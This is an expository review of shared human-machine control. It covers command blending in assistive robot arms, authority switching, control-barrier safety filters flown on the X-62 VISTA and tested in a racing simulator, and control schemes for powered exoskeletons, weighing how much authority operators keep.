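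Dragan and Srinivasa tested two ways of turning the machine's confidence, $c$, into a weight on its commands. In the timid mode, the weight rose with confidence but levelled off before the machine had full control. In the aggressive mode, the machine took full control as soon as confidence passed a threshold. Eight students steered a robot arm by moving their own bodies, and each tried to grasp the farther of two objects. In half the tasks, the researchers gave the machine the correct goal. In the other half, the machine assumed the goal was the nearest object, which was wrong until the user steered closer to the right one.

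Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and those with a wrong guess took 30 seconds longer than those with a correct one. The aggressive mode was 19 seconds slower overall, but only because the experiment made the software wrong so often. On hard tasks with a correct guess, every user was faster in the aggressive mode. The researchers estimated that this mode would be faster overall if the robot guessed wrong less than 16% of the time. With eight users, that figure is a rough guide to how accurate a robot has to be before it can take charge so readily.

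Users mostly preferred whichever mode was faster. But when the task was easy and the robot guessed correctly, some chose the timid mode despite a slight delay because they felt more in control. Others followed the arm's movements in the aggressive mode without realising that they were no longer steering it. So users can feel in control when they are not steering the robot, as long as it does what they intended.

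In a later paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that the relative weight of human and robot commands should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on who the user is.

### Faster, but less in control

Javdani and colleagues tried to help users before the goal was clear. Their software scores each possible movement by its expected cost over all the goals:

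$$\text{score}(u) = \sum_g P(g)\,Q_g(u)$$

$P(g)$ is the current probability of goal $g$, and $Q_g(u)$ is the penalty for making movement $u$ and then continuing to that goal. The robot makes the movement with the lowest score. If the cup and the bottle are both ahead of the hand, moving forward helps with either, so the arm advances even when it is unclear which one the user wants. If the hand is midway between them, no movement helps with both, so the arm waits for the user.

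Ten people with experience in robotics compared this method with ordinary blending, in which the robot helps only with the most likely goal. Each person used two joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup with both methods. Half started with each method. Everyone had practised beforehand, and nobody knew how either method worked. Both methods used hand-written cost functions based on distance.

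People finished significantly faster with the new method and gave significantly less joystick input. They recognised that it was faster but reported feeling more in control with ordinary blending. One participant who had learned to work faster with the new method said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of it's own." The average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (preferring blending) to 7 (preferring the new method). That preference was not statistically significant with so few people, but it surprised the researchers, who had expected users to prefer the faster method.

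The recorded movements suggest why users' preferences differed. Some of those who liked the new method let the robot do most of the work and corrected it only when needed. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, although they could still finish sooner with its help. One user grew to like the method slightly once they had learned how it behaved, so longer practice might have changed the result. One session isn't enough to tell whether people would get used to the method or switch it off.

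### When the goal is not on the list

All these methods choose from a list of goals. If the user wants something else, the software can assign a high probability to a wrong goal, because Bayes' rule compares the listed goals only with each other. Suppose the user is heading for the sink, but the list contains only a cup and a bottle. The observed path might have a likelihood of one in 1,000 if the goal were the cup and one in 100,000 if it were the bottle. Both goals fit the path poorly, but the cup fits 100 times better, so its probability comes out at 99%. If that probability sets $a$, the user loses almost all control despite steering correctly towards the sink.

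Zurek, Bobu and colleagues reproduced this failure with a simulated arm in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021). As the arm followed an ideal path to an unlisted goal, the probability assigned to one wrong goal quickly rose to 1, and the user's share of control fell to zero.

Their remedy is to ask how well the best goal explains the path, as well as whether it beats the others. In simplified form, the software calculates

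$$\hat\beta = \frac{n}{2E}, \qquad a = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{1}{\hat\beta}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of time steps multiplied by the number of directions the user can command, and $E$ is the extra cost of the user's path compared with the best path to the predicted goal. With $n = 60$ and an extra cost of 5, $\hat\beta$ is 6 and the machine's share is 0.83. If the extra cost is 40, $\hat\beta$ falls to 0.75 and the machine's share is zero. A user who moves in a way that no listed goal explains therefore gets full control.

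Eleven people, most with a technical background, tried the method with a keyboard and a simulated arm. For a listed goal, it did about as well as ordinary blending. For an unlisted goal or task, users made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with ordinary blending, and did about as well as with no assistance. In one unlisted task, pouring from a cup, ordinary blending forced users towards a wrong goal and kept them from pouring. It also moved the arm more smoothly than the other methods did, so a test of smoothness alone would have ranked it best.

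The software could also learn a new task from five demonstrations and then help with it. Its model of the task is therefore learned, but the formula that sets $a$ is still a written rule. In an assistive robot, a user with very unsteady movements may seem to want an unlisted object when they want a listed one. The robot could then withdraw its help from the user who needs it most.

### Pushing on the same handle

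In the blending described so far, the computer combines the user's command with its own after reading the joystick. The user can hold the joystick fully left while the arm goes right, and the joystick gives no sign of why. In haptic shared control, a motor moves the handle the user holds, and the handle's position is the command, so the user can feel the machine's contribution and push against it.

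Dragan and Srinivasa treat one version of this, a software guide rail that keeps a tool near a path, as another form of blending in which the stiffness of the rail sets the weight. A spring model shows how. Suppose the person tries to hold the handle at $x_h$ with an arm of stiffness $K_h$, and the motor pulls it towards $x_m$ with stiffness $K_m$. The handle settles where the two forces balance:

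$$x = \frac{K_h x_h + K_m x_m}{K_h + K_m}, \qquad a = \frac{K_m}{K_h + K_m}$$

The same blending rule applies here, but the person can now change the weight by tensing the arm, without pressing a button or changing modes. With invented stiffnesses of 300 newtons per metre for a relaxed arm and 100 for the motor, the motor's weight $a$ is 0.25. If the person tenses the arm to 900, $a$ falls to 0.1. At the post, the two forces could still average out to a collision course, but the person would feel the motor pushing left and could give way or stop in time.

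In the same model, a person's resistance has little effect if the motor is stiff enough. At a stiffness of 30,000 newtons per metre, $a$ is 0.99 with a relaxed arm and still 0.97 with a tense one, so the person feels the machine clearly but can hardly alter the outcome. Capping the motor's force can restore the person's authority. If the cap is 15 newtons, about the weight of a 1.5 kg bag, anyone who can push harder than that can overpower the motor, however stiff its spring is below the cap. The cap has to suit the individual user, since a force that a healthy adult barely notices may overpower someone with weak muscles. It also has to allow for tiredness, because a conflict may last longer than the user's strength, as it can on a 737 with a badly trimmed stabilizer.

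A handle motor weak enough for the operator to overpower does not guarantee the operator control if a computer between the handle and the machine discards the handle's input. Pilots using the experimental sidesticks at Delft could push against the stick's guidance, but the hard limits applied downstream of the stick stayed in place.

### Switching control instead of mixing it

Switching avoids the averaging problem because only one party's command reaches the motors at a time. The robot passes the post on the right if the user has control and on the left if the machine does. The danger instead comes when control changes. Trautman describes a driver who looks up from a phone, wrongly thinks the automated car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. If grabbing the wheel gives the driver full control, the car swerves.

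Banik and Hovakimyan (2025) use game theory to calculate when control should pass between human and machine. In their model, a human override succeeds with probability $p$. The game's state consists of the vehicle's motion and which party has control. Both parties try to minimise the same total, which includes a running penalty for errors and effort, a penalty $c_h$ when the human makes a request, and a penalty $c_m$ when the machine does. The penalty $c_h$ can represent the effort of turning attention back to the task.

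Suppose the machine has control and leaving it there would cost $\Delta$ more in future than giving control to the human. If neither requests a change, the cost is $\Delta$. If only the human tries to override, the attempt succeeds with probability $p$, so the expected cost is $c_h + (1-p)\Delta$. If both request the change, it always succeeds and costs $c_h + c_m$. The table compares these choices using the invented values $\Delta = 10$, $c_h = 3$ and $c_m = 2$.

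| Chance that an override succeeds | Leave the machine in control | Human overrides alone | Both request the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 5 |

An override by the human alone can be the best choice only if $p$ is at least $c_h/(c_h + c_m)$, which is 0.6 here. In the top row, trying to override is worse than doing nothing, because the attempt takes effort and usually fails. For a designer, this is a reason to repair the override, not to leave the machine alone.

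Agreement is also easier in the model than it was in the accidents described earlier, because joint handover relies on both parties sharing one estimate of $\Delta$. On the 737 MAX, the software was acting on a false sensor reading, and nothing in that reading would have prompted a handover request. The 2025 paper includes a version in which the parties have different goals. But when the human has control, its solution requires both parties to put the same value on a change of control, so it doesn't cover a dispute over who should have control.

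The two 2026 papers by Banik and Hovakimyan give $p$ different meanings. *Flip-Team* defines it as the chance that an override attempt succeeds, which depends on things such as interface delays. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* defines it as the likelihood that the human chooses to intervene. The equations are the same, but a low value calls for a better override mechanism in the first case and a more attentive operator in the second.

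The results come entirely from simulation. In *Flip-Team*, a car keeps to its lane at 15 metres per second, and the human driver is an equation that steers more strongly than the machine's equation. The calculated switching policy, starting with the machine in control, has a worst-case cost about 19% lower than leaving the machine in control throughout, but only about 1% lower than leaving the human in control. Nearly all the gain therefore comes from letting the human drive.

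The other 2026 paper simulates a small drone descending to a set height. In the results table, the switching policy has a penalty 11% lower than constant machine control and 6% lower than constant human control. The reductions given in the paper's conclusion, 47% and 35%, do not match that table. A simple rule that called in the human whenever the height and speed error grew too large did worse than never switching, because it did not account for the penalty on each switch or whether the human was likely to respond.

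On a real robot, the software would have to estimate $p$. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest counting how often the operator intervenes while the machine has control and has not asked for a handover. That count would be low for an operator who had stopped paying attention, but also for an alert operator whose machine had made no mistakes.

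## Safety filters that change an operator's command

A safety filter is software that passes an operator's command unchanged if the command is safe, and otherwise replaces it with a safe one, usually the one closest to the original. Unlike blending and switching, it doesn't require the machine to have its own plan for the task. Airbus's hard limits work roughly this way for bank, pitch and a few other quantities. Over about the past decade, researchers have developed a general method for building such filters, with a proof that the machine stays safe if certain assumptions hold.

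### The safe set and the barrier

Engineers first choose a function $h$ of the machine's state $x$, such as its position and speed. The function is positive where the machine is safe, zero at the edge of danger and negative beyond it. The states with $h(x) \ge 0$ form the safe set, and a machine that starts in this set should never leave it.

The function $h$ is a control barrier function if, in every state, at least one available command $u$ satisfies

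$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is a function that is zero at zero and rises with $h$. The machine may move towards the edge of the safe set, but the speed at which it may approach falls to zero at the edge, so it may not cross. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) explains that some earlier versions required $\dot h \ge 0$ everywhere, which is stricter than safety needs. Under that rule, a robot could never move closer to a wall, even from the far side of the room.

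Many times a second, the filter looks for the allowed command closest to the operator's command $u_h$:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_h\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Suppose an operator drives a robot towards a wall at a distance $d$ and directly commands its approach speed $v$. Let $h = d$. Approaching the wall reduces $d$ at the rate $v$, so $\dot h = -v$. A simple choice for $\alpha$, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) also uses, is a constant multiplied by $h$. If the constant is 0.5 per second, the condition becomes

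$$v \le 0.5\,d$$

When the robot is 4 metres from the wall, the filter limits its speed towards the wall to 2 m/s. The filter reduces a request for 3 m/s to 2 m/s, but doesn't change a request for 1 m/s or any request to back away. If the operator asks for 3 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it, the robot moves at 2 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it, because the filter removes only the excess speed towards the wall.

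An operator who keeps requesting 3 m/s notices nothing until the robot is 6 metres from the wall. The filter then gradually slows the robot, which is 2.2 metres away after two seconds and 0.5 metres away after five. In theory, it never touches the wall. A larger constant makes the filter act later and more abruptly. With a constant of 2 instead of 0.5, it would wait until 1.5 metres and then brake four times as hard.

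### What the guarantee assumes

Ames and colleagues give a proof that a controller satisfying this condition keeps the machine in its safe set. The proof concerns a set of equations, so a real robot is equally safe only if the model is correct, the measurements are accurate, the actuators are powerful enough, and the safe set contains the right response.

False measurements are the easiest way to lock out the operator. If the robot is 4 metres from the wall but its sensor is stuck at 0.2 metres, the filter limits forward speed to 0.1 m/s and the robot needs 40 seconds to reach the wall, though the operator can still reverse at full speed. A reading of −1 metre, as if the robot had already passed the boundary, would be worse. The nearest allowed command would then be to reverse at 0.5 m/s, so the robot would back away even if the operator told it to stop. Something similar happened on Qantas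 72, when a false angle of attack made the computers push the nose down. Overestimating the distance removes the protection. If the wall is 1 metre away and the sensor is stuck at 4 metres, the filter allows 2 m/s and the robot can hit the wall in half a second.

A model can also omit something that moves the machine. Suppose the boundary is a painted line instead of a wall, and the floor slopes so that the robot rolls towards it at 0.3 m/s on top of its commanded speed. If the operator keeps driving forward, the robot crosses the line and settles 0.6 metres beyond it, where the filter commands 0.3 m/s in reverse and cancels the effect of the slope. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) generalises this result, showing that a disturbed machine stays within an enlarged version of the safe set. Engineers who know the largest likely disturbance can compensate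 by moving the filter's boundary inwards, in this case to 0.6 metres before the line.

The basic version of the optimisation assumes unlimited actuator power. The filter in the example starts to slow a robot moving at 3 m/s when it is 6 metres from the wall, but a robot that can brake at only 0.5 m/s² needs 9 metres to stop. Even if it braked fully from that point, it would hit the wall at about 1.7 m/s.

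If a robot's pedal sets acceleration instead of speed, $\dot h = -v$ doesn't contain the command, so no command can make the condition true at that instant. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that this happens even with unlimited actuation. The usual remedy is to include speed in the barrier, for instance $h = d - v^2/2b$, where $b$ is the strongest braking available. This function is positive as long as the robot can still stop before the wall.

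A safe set may also exclude the action the situation calls for. If a lorry is reversing towards the robot and the only refuge is a gap beside the wall, the operator needs to reach the gap quickly. The filter would slow the robot more and more as it approached, because $h$ takes account of the wall but not the lorry. Defenders of soft limits make the same objection to a 2.5 g cap, because a pilot may need to exceed it to avoid a mountain.

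Staying in the safe set also does not ensure that the machine reaches its target. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses controllers that would always bring the machine to its target if nothing interfered. With a filter added, the machine may stop in the wrong place, circle indefinitely or move away without limit. For example, a robot heading for a target directly behind a wide obstacle can stop permanently in front of the obstacle. A human operator would usually notice and steer round it, which is one reason to apply such filters to people's commands as well as to automatic ones.

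### Guardrails on a fighter jet

In September 2024, researchers working with the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a rule-based filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 used for research. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the flights as the first known use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. The filter's designers say it can supervise both human pilots and AI flight controllers, since it can adjust a command from either. But a human pilot flew all the reported tests, so the claim about AI controllers is based on the filter's design rather than on flight results.

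The filter enforced three kinds of limit. It kept the load factor between 0.2 and 4 g, the altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and the aircraft on one side of a geofence, which is an imaginary wall on the map. For load factor, the software simply capped the command. For altitude and the geofence, it used a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter:

1. The software simulates the path the aircraft would follow if it began the backup turn now.
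2. It finds the smallest safety margin, $m$, along that path, and checks that the aircraft could complete the turn.
3. It blends the pilot's command with the backup command by the same weighted sum as in assistive robots, but the safety margin sets the machine's weight, $\lambda$, instead of a guess about the user's goal:

$$\lambda = e^{-\beta m}$$

The constant $\beta$ determines how early the backup begins to affect the command. The backup has 5% of the weight when $\beta m$ is 3, half when it is 0.7, and all of it when it is zero. Auto GCAS also tests an escape path, but it leaves the pilot in control until the last moment and then takes full control.

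This choice of weight prevents two safe commands from averaging into a collision at the boundary, because the backup command has all the weight there. However, $\lambda$ depends on the aircraft's state and not on the pilot's command, so near a limit Guardrails also weakens a harmless command until the margin has grown. The optimisation in the wall example would pass that command unchanged. The designers accepted this because the optimisation needs derivatives of the barrier, which take a lot of computation for a model as complex as an aircraft's.

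Over five flights, Guardrails completed all 14 planned test points, and in many of them the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. During one geofence test, the pilot commanded hard rolls towards the fence for about 25 seconds. The backup command had nearly all the weight, and the aircraft kept flying parallel to the fence. This lockout was intentional and applied in only one direction. In a later test, the pilot regained control on turning away from the fence. The pilot could also disengage the whole system, and ended one test that way.

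In the altitude test, the pilot always kept some authority, and the aircraft stayed within its limits. But when the pilot kept pushing towards the floor, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as the balance shifted between the pilot's command and the backup. A steeper blending function would have reduced the motion by taking more control from the pilot, and the researchers chose not to use one. They also found that the filter began to act relatively far from the floor, which could cause nuisance activations in normal service.

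Two of the assumptions behind the guarantee did not quite hold in flight. The measured load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, because the aircraft responded to commands in a more complicated way than the model predicted. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests. The model treated it as a point with zero angle of attack and left out changes in airspeed, so slowing down did not count as leaving the safe set. The researchers suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. Without them, a filter could let a jet slow towards a stall while keeping it above an altitude floor.

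Fourteen successes are encouraging but can't establish high reliability. Even if the tests were independent, the true failure rate in similar conditions could be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. The results also come from the developers themselves, and Singletary runs 3Laws, a company that turns such methods into products.

### Gradual or last-moment intervention

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety filter. Some typically intervene only at the edge of the safe set. Designers of barrier filters can tune how strongly the filter intervenes before the system reaches that edge. A filter that intervenes early does so more often, but each correction can be smaller. It isn't obvious which kind an operator would prefer.

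Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, compared the two with 83 people in a car-racing simulator. Their filter is learned. A neural network trained for more than three weeks to estimate a safety value $V$, which is roughly the smallest distance the car will keep from the track's edge and the other car if it drives as safely as possible from now on. The network also estimates $Q(u)$, the same distance if the driver's next command is $u$ and the car drives as safely as possible after that. The filter looks for a command close to the driver's that satisfies

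$$Q(u) \ge 0.7\,V$$

If $V$ is 2 metres, the next command must leave it at 1.4 metres or more, which is 0.7 times its current value. The filter checks 30 times a second, so $V$ can fall by two-thirds in a tenth of a second. The researchers chose 0.7 after trying the filter themselves, and a later test with a computer driver supported that choice. A higher factor made the ride smoother but changed the driver's commands more.

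The last-resort filter used the same network but did nothing until $V$ reached zero. It then replaced the driver's command with the network's safest one. Arrows on the screen showed how each filter was changing the steering and pedals.

Of the participants, 29 drove with the gradual filter, 29 with the last-resort filter and 25 with none. The researchers balanced the groups for driving and racing experience. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes in their assigned condition, then another five without help. Before the middle session, the researchers told everyone, including those without a filter, that they might receive AI assistance.

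Drivers with the gradual filter left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers and had significantly fewer failures overall, with almost none during the assisted session. Collisions with the other car did not differ significantly, and the two filters did not differ significantly in safety. The gradual filter intervened for 30.3% of the session, against 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but it changed the driver's input less on average (0.184 against 0.305, where steering, throttle and brake each ranged from −1 to 1).

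Participants with the gradual filter reported significantly more control, a smoother drive and greater satisfaction than those with the last-resort filter. This suggests that the size and abruptness of interventions matter more to drivers than how often they occur. Unassisted drivers gave the highest average ratings for control and smoothness. Their ratings weren't significantly higher than the gradual group's, but with fewer than 30 people in each group, that doesn't show that the gradual filter didn't reduce drivers' feeling of control.

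The ratings of predictability are much less reliable. Drivers with the last-resort filter rated the assistant less predictable than unassisted drivers did, but the unassisted drivers had no assistant to rate. Answers to the two questions on predictability also agreed poorly, with a consistency score of 0.175, while researchers usually want at least 0.7.

In the final session, without any filter, average lap times rose in both filter groups and fell in the group that never had help. The difference was not significant, but it is consistent with some drivers relying on the filter instead of learning when to brake.

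The learned filter's guarantee holds only if the network's estimates are correct, which Oh and colleagues did not try to prove. When the software searched all possible commands for the one nearest the driver's, the safety results were poor because of errors in those estimates. The researchers therefore limited the search to the line between the driver's command and the network's safest one. They also accepted a weaker guarantee against collisions by not training the network for deliberate ramming by the other car. A filter prepared for ramming would have prevented driving side by side, which is a normal part of racing and necessary for overtaking.

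### Limiting the machine's assistance

A filter can also limit the machine's commands instead of the operator's. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026), the pilot's command always reaches the aircraft in full. The machine adds assistance $u_m$, and a rule-based filter chooses the allowed assistance closest to the machine's proposal.

The filter needs a reference flight to compare with the assisted one. An earlier method by the same researchers, published in 2025, calculated its limits from the aircraft's actual motion, which faulty assistance had already altered. Suppose a fault pushes the nose down by one degree every second. A 2-degree limit measured from the nose's position one second earlier would never stop it, but the same limit measured from where the pilot alone would have held the nose would stop it after two seconds. The original MCAS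 had a similar weakness because each command moved the stabilizer by a set amount from where the previous command had left it.

When the assistance engages, the new method therefore starts a simulation of the same pilot and aircraft without it. One limit keeps the real aircraft close to the simulated one. Two more keep the pilot's workload between an upper and a lower bound based on the simulation. The lower bound is needed because a pilot with too little to do may lose track of the situation. Workload is defined as the square of the pilot's command plus the square of its rate of change, so it measures movement of the controls, not mental effort.

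Turning the assistance off always satisfies all three limits, so the optimisation always has a solution. With no assistance, the real and simulated aircraft obey the same equations and follow the same target, so the gap between them, as the method measures it, cannot grow. The workload bounds allow for the largest difference that the permitted gap could cause. A filter on the operator's command lacks the same guarantee of a solution, because it can't leave a dangerous command unchanged.

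Uzun and Yildiz tested the method on a simulated F-16 whose pilot had to follow a changing pitch target. The pilot and the assistant were both mathematical models, so no people took part. The table gives the change in tracking error compared with the pilot alone, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Assistance | Without the filter | With the filter | Time the filter changed the assistance |
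|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | −30.2% | −12.9% | 57.7% |
| Drifting steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% | 100% |
| Frozen at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% | 100% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% | 67.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% | 97.2% |

The filter removed most of the harm from every fault, but it also removed more than half the benefit of properly working assistance. A looser limit on the gap would preserve more of the benefit but let through more of a fault.

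"Always allowed" means only that the limits never require assistance. It doesn't mean the pilot has a switch for turning assistance off. The proof assumes a trained pilot who can keep the aircraft stable alone, so it doesn't apply to a pilot who has fainted. The simulated F-16 kept its basic stabilising feedback throughout, so disengaging removed only the extra help.

The simulation without assistance also needs the pilot's intention as an input. In the test, the software had the pitch target and its rates of change. A real pilot might pull up suddenly to avoid another aircraft, while the simulated pilot kept flying towards the old target. The difference between the two flights would then come from the pilot's decision and not from a fault in the assistance, and the filter could restrict help just when the pilot needed it.

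## Powered exoskeletons and hardsuits

Straps hold a powered exoskeleton to the body, so a wearer who objects to the machine's movement usually can't let go, as a pilot can let go of the stick, or step back, as the user of a robot arm can. If a motor bends the suit's knee, the wearer's knee bends too, so a wrong command can injure a joint or throw the wearer off balance.

The wearer of a powered suit feels every movement immediately and can push back, but this may have no effect if the motor is stronger or the software misinterprets the push. The evidence on these suits comes mostly from laboratory tests on a handful of people, with little from service records.

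### From intention to torque

A suit's control software typically has three layers. The top layer estimates which movement the wearer intends. The middle layer calculates the torque, or turning force, that each joint should supply, and the bottom layer drives the motors to deliver it. If the top layer's estimate is wrong, the lower layers still act on it, so the suit can make the wrong movement even when every motor works correctly.

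Young, Gannon and Ferris (2017), in *A Biomechanical Comparison of Proportional Electromyography Control to Biological Torque Control*, compared two rule-based ways of estimating intention on the same hip exoskeleton. Ten able-bodied people walked on a treadmill in a 6.8 kg frame, whose air-driven pistons could apply up to 21 newton metres (Nm) at the hip. One controller divided each step into phases according to the force under the foot:

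1. When the load on the foot rises above 15% of body weight, the pistons push the thigh back.
2. When the load has dropped 5% from its first peak, they switch off.
3. When it has risen 5% from the low point that follows, they pull the thigh forward, in proportion to the load.
4. When the load falls below 15% of body weight, the software classes the leg as swinging and switches the pistons off.

The other controller used electrodes on the skin to measure electrical activity in the buttock and thigh muscles, and assisted in proportion to it. This activity begins slightly before the muscle produces force, so the suit can respond early. Compared with walking in the unpowered frame, people used 13% less energy with the muscle signals and 7% less with the phase rules. Only the 13% reduction was statistically significant.

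Neither method avoids the problem of gait phase. The front thigh muscle also contracts early in the step to straighten the knee, so the muscle controller ignored its signal at that point. A wearer who suddenly wanted to lift that leg would have got no help. Under the phase rules, if a wearer stopped during the third phase with full body weight on the leg, the load would never drop below 15%, so the pistons would keep pulling the thigh forward with about 17 Nm. A healthy adult's hip is several times stronger than that, but the same rule in a stronger suit could tip the wearer over. The published rules imply this failure, but the trial did not report it.

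Learned software can replace such thresholds. One learning method divided the gait of a person wearing a commercial Ekso exoskeleton into phases after only 30 seconds of movement data. By 2024, researchers had also trained hip controllers in simulation and used them on people. Nextgov's *Army Researchers Examine Soldiers’ Brain and Muscle Responses to Smart ‘ExoBoot’* (2021) describes US Army research on a boot that adapts to its wearer in real time. The wearer also adapts to the boot, so a test on the first day may not predict how they will work together a month later. A learned estimate may handle irregular steps better than fixed thresholds, but it is harder to inspect. Engineers can still use a rule-based limit to cap the torque.

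### How BLEEX followed its wearer

The Berkeley Lower Extremity Exoskeleton (BLEEX), a pair of powered legs with rule-based control, did not have to identify the wearer's intended movement. It carried a 34 kg load at 0.9 metres per second. Huang, Steger and Kazerooni explain in *Hybrid Control of the Berkeley Lower Extremity Exoskeleton (BLEEX)* that its original controller took no direct measurement from the wearer and used positive feedback to make the suit more sensitive to forces the wearer applied.

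A single joint shows the principle, leaving out gravity and friction. If the suit's leg has inertia $J$, the motor applies torque $T$ and the wearer applies torque $d$, the angular acceleration $\dot\omega$ obeys

$$J\dot\omega = T + d$$

The software measures how the suit is moving and supplies most of the torque that this motion needs:

$$T = \left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)\hat J\,\dot\omega$$

Here $\hat J$ is the software's estimate of the inertia, and $s$ is the factor by which the suit should feel lighter. Combining the two equations gives the torque left for the wearer:

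$$d = \left[J - \left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)\hat J\right]\dot\omega$$

If the estimate is exact and $s$ is 10, the wearer supplies a tenth of the torque and the leg feels a tenth as heavy. But the wearer's share is the small difference between the torque the movement needs and the torque the motor supplies, so a small error in the estimate changes it greatly. An estimate 5% too high makes the leg feel only an eighteenth as heavy. At 11% too high, the leg offers no resistance, and beyond that the motor supplies more torque than the movement needs, so the leg can accelerate out of control.

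If the suit feels $1/s$ as heavy as it is, the estimate of its inertia can be too high by a fraction of at most $1/(s-1)$. This margin is 100% if the suit feels half as heavy and 11% if it feels a tenth as heavy, so the more completely the suit follows its wearer, the more accurate its model has to be. Taking off a backpack could use up the margin. If the pack made up a fifth of the inertia and the software didn't account for its removal, the estimate would be 25% too high.

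Huang and colleagues later designed a "mixed" controller to handle changing loads better. It kept the original method for the swinging leg but controlled the position of the standing leg, so it had to measure the wearer's posture, which the original method did not require.

The original method also can't distinguish the wearer's push from anyone else's. A bystander's shove adds to $d$ and moves the suit as easily as the wearer's own effort does. The wearer has to correct the movement, so even a suit that follows this well depends on a wearer who can balance it.

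### Sharing control with the suit

BLEEX followed its wearer and had no task of its own. *Shared autonomy and positive power control for powered exoskeletons* (Beiter, Srinivasan and Leonessa, 2024) describes a Virginia Tech framework in which the suit learns a repetitive task from the wearer and then performs it alone. The team used the two arms of a Sarcos exoskeleton, fixed to a stand, with five motorised joints in each arm. The wearer's back is fixed to a plate, but their arms touch the machine only at two handles, which measure force.

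The software weighs two aims. One is to accelerate the hand in the direction the wearer pushes, and the other is to follow the learned path. The balance depends on a number called acceptance, written here as $q$, which the software keeps between 0.1 and 1. At 1, the suit follows its path and ignores the wearer's push. Acceptance changes at the rate

$$\dot q = 1 - \frac{\lambda f}{\beta}$$

where $f$ is the force on the handle, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are settings. The paper prints this equation with the opposite sign, which would give the suit more control the harder the wearer resisted, but the version here matches the behaviour in the experiment. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 33$ newtons, a push of more than 33 newtons lowers acceptance and a gentler one raises it.

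In the experiment, the wearer's aim had a weight of $100(1-q)$ and the machine's had $1000q$. This works out as the blending rule used in robot arms, with a machine share of

$$a = \frac{1000q}{1000q + 100(1-q)}$$

At an acceptance of 0.5, the machine's share is 91%. Even at the minimum of 0.1 it is 53%, which the researchers intended to some extent, since they wanted the suit to keep indicating its own aim to the wearer. The wearer can still prevail at low acceptance, because a harder push asks for a larger acceleration. With the published settings, holding the hand 10 cm away from a stationary target takes about 18 newtons at an acceptance of 0.1 and 160 at 0.5. At 1, no force is enough. (These figures ignore a small term that keeps the arm in a comfortable posture.)

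Full acceptance therefore locks the wearer out, but the wearer can end the lockout by pushing firmly. The push doesn't move the arm at first, but it lowers acceptance until the arm begins to respond. Beiter and colleagues see this force as a way for the wearer to communicate with the controller, and they set the required force high enough that just holding the handles doesn't disturb the suit.

In the main trial, one arm moved without a load. The user first corrected the suit's path into a triangle, and by the sixth cycle the suit was tracing the triangle alone. When the user switched to a square in the eighth cycle, average acceptance fell to 0.5, and then to 0.2 in the ninth. The suit reached full acceptance of one square by the eleventh cycle, but the user kept correcting it until settling on the final shape in the eighteenth.

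The settings strongly affected how the suit felt. Lowering $\beta$ to 22 newtons made it much easier to take back control. When the researchers also lowered $\lambda$ to 0.75, the suit became unstable in one trial, and the user repeatedly had to correct it. They expect the right settings to differ between people, and had not yet run a full user study.

A larger problem is that the rule treats not pushing as agreement. Contented wearers stop pushing, but so do wearers who have fainted, and in both cases the suit moves towards full control. A wearer too weak to push with 33 newtons could never lower acceptance. On this machine, that wearer could at least let go of the handles, but a suit strapped along the arm would move the arm with it.

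### Which decisions to leave to the wearer

Giving the wearer more authority can also make matters worse. In *Shared Control in Exoskeletons*, a Delft University of Technology thesis, Siebinga (2018) studied suits for people with paralysed legs, who can't feel their legs but can sense when they are losing their balance. Siebinga therefore let the machine make the steps and let the wearer adjust one feature of each step to recover from a push.

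Twelve volunteers used two motorised handles to steer a simulated exoskeleton that could fall only forwards or backwards. The handles moved with the simulated hips so that users could feel where the legs were. Six volunteers could change how long the leg took to swing, and the other six could change the step length. Increasingly strong pushes eventually made the exoskeleton fall. Each person completed 20 recorded runs, which Siebinga compared with 120 runs in which nobody intervened.

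| Measure | No human control | Control of swing time | Control of step length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps before a fall | Baseline | Significantly more | Significantly fewer |
| Falls in the opposite direction to the pushes | 0 of 120 | 7 of 120 | 39 of 120 |
| Runs with corrections in both directions | None | 11 of 120 | 69 of 120 |

A fall against the direction of the pushes indicates that the person caused it by overcorrecting. Four of the six people who controlled step length said they found it hard to judge how much to correct. They were also at a disadvantage because the simulated motors could accelerate the body only so fast, so extra time helped more than a longer step did. This supports the earlier design rule that authority should not exceed ability, though nobody in the experiment wore a suit or risked a real fall.

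Another option is a filter that leaves decisions with the wearer and rejects or replaces only harmful actions. One simulation applied such a filter to a body hopping on a springy leg. The filter intervened 40% of the time to keep an unskilled user upright, and about 20% of the time for a skilled user, who could change speed and direction. This difference arose without anyone having to set a skill level.

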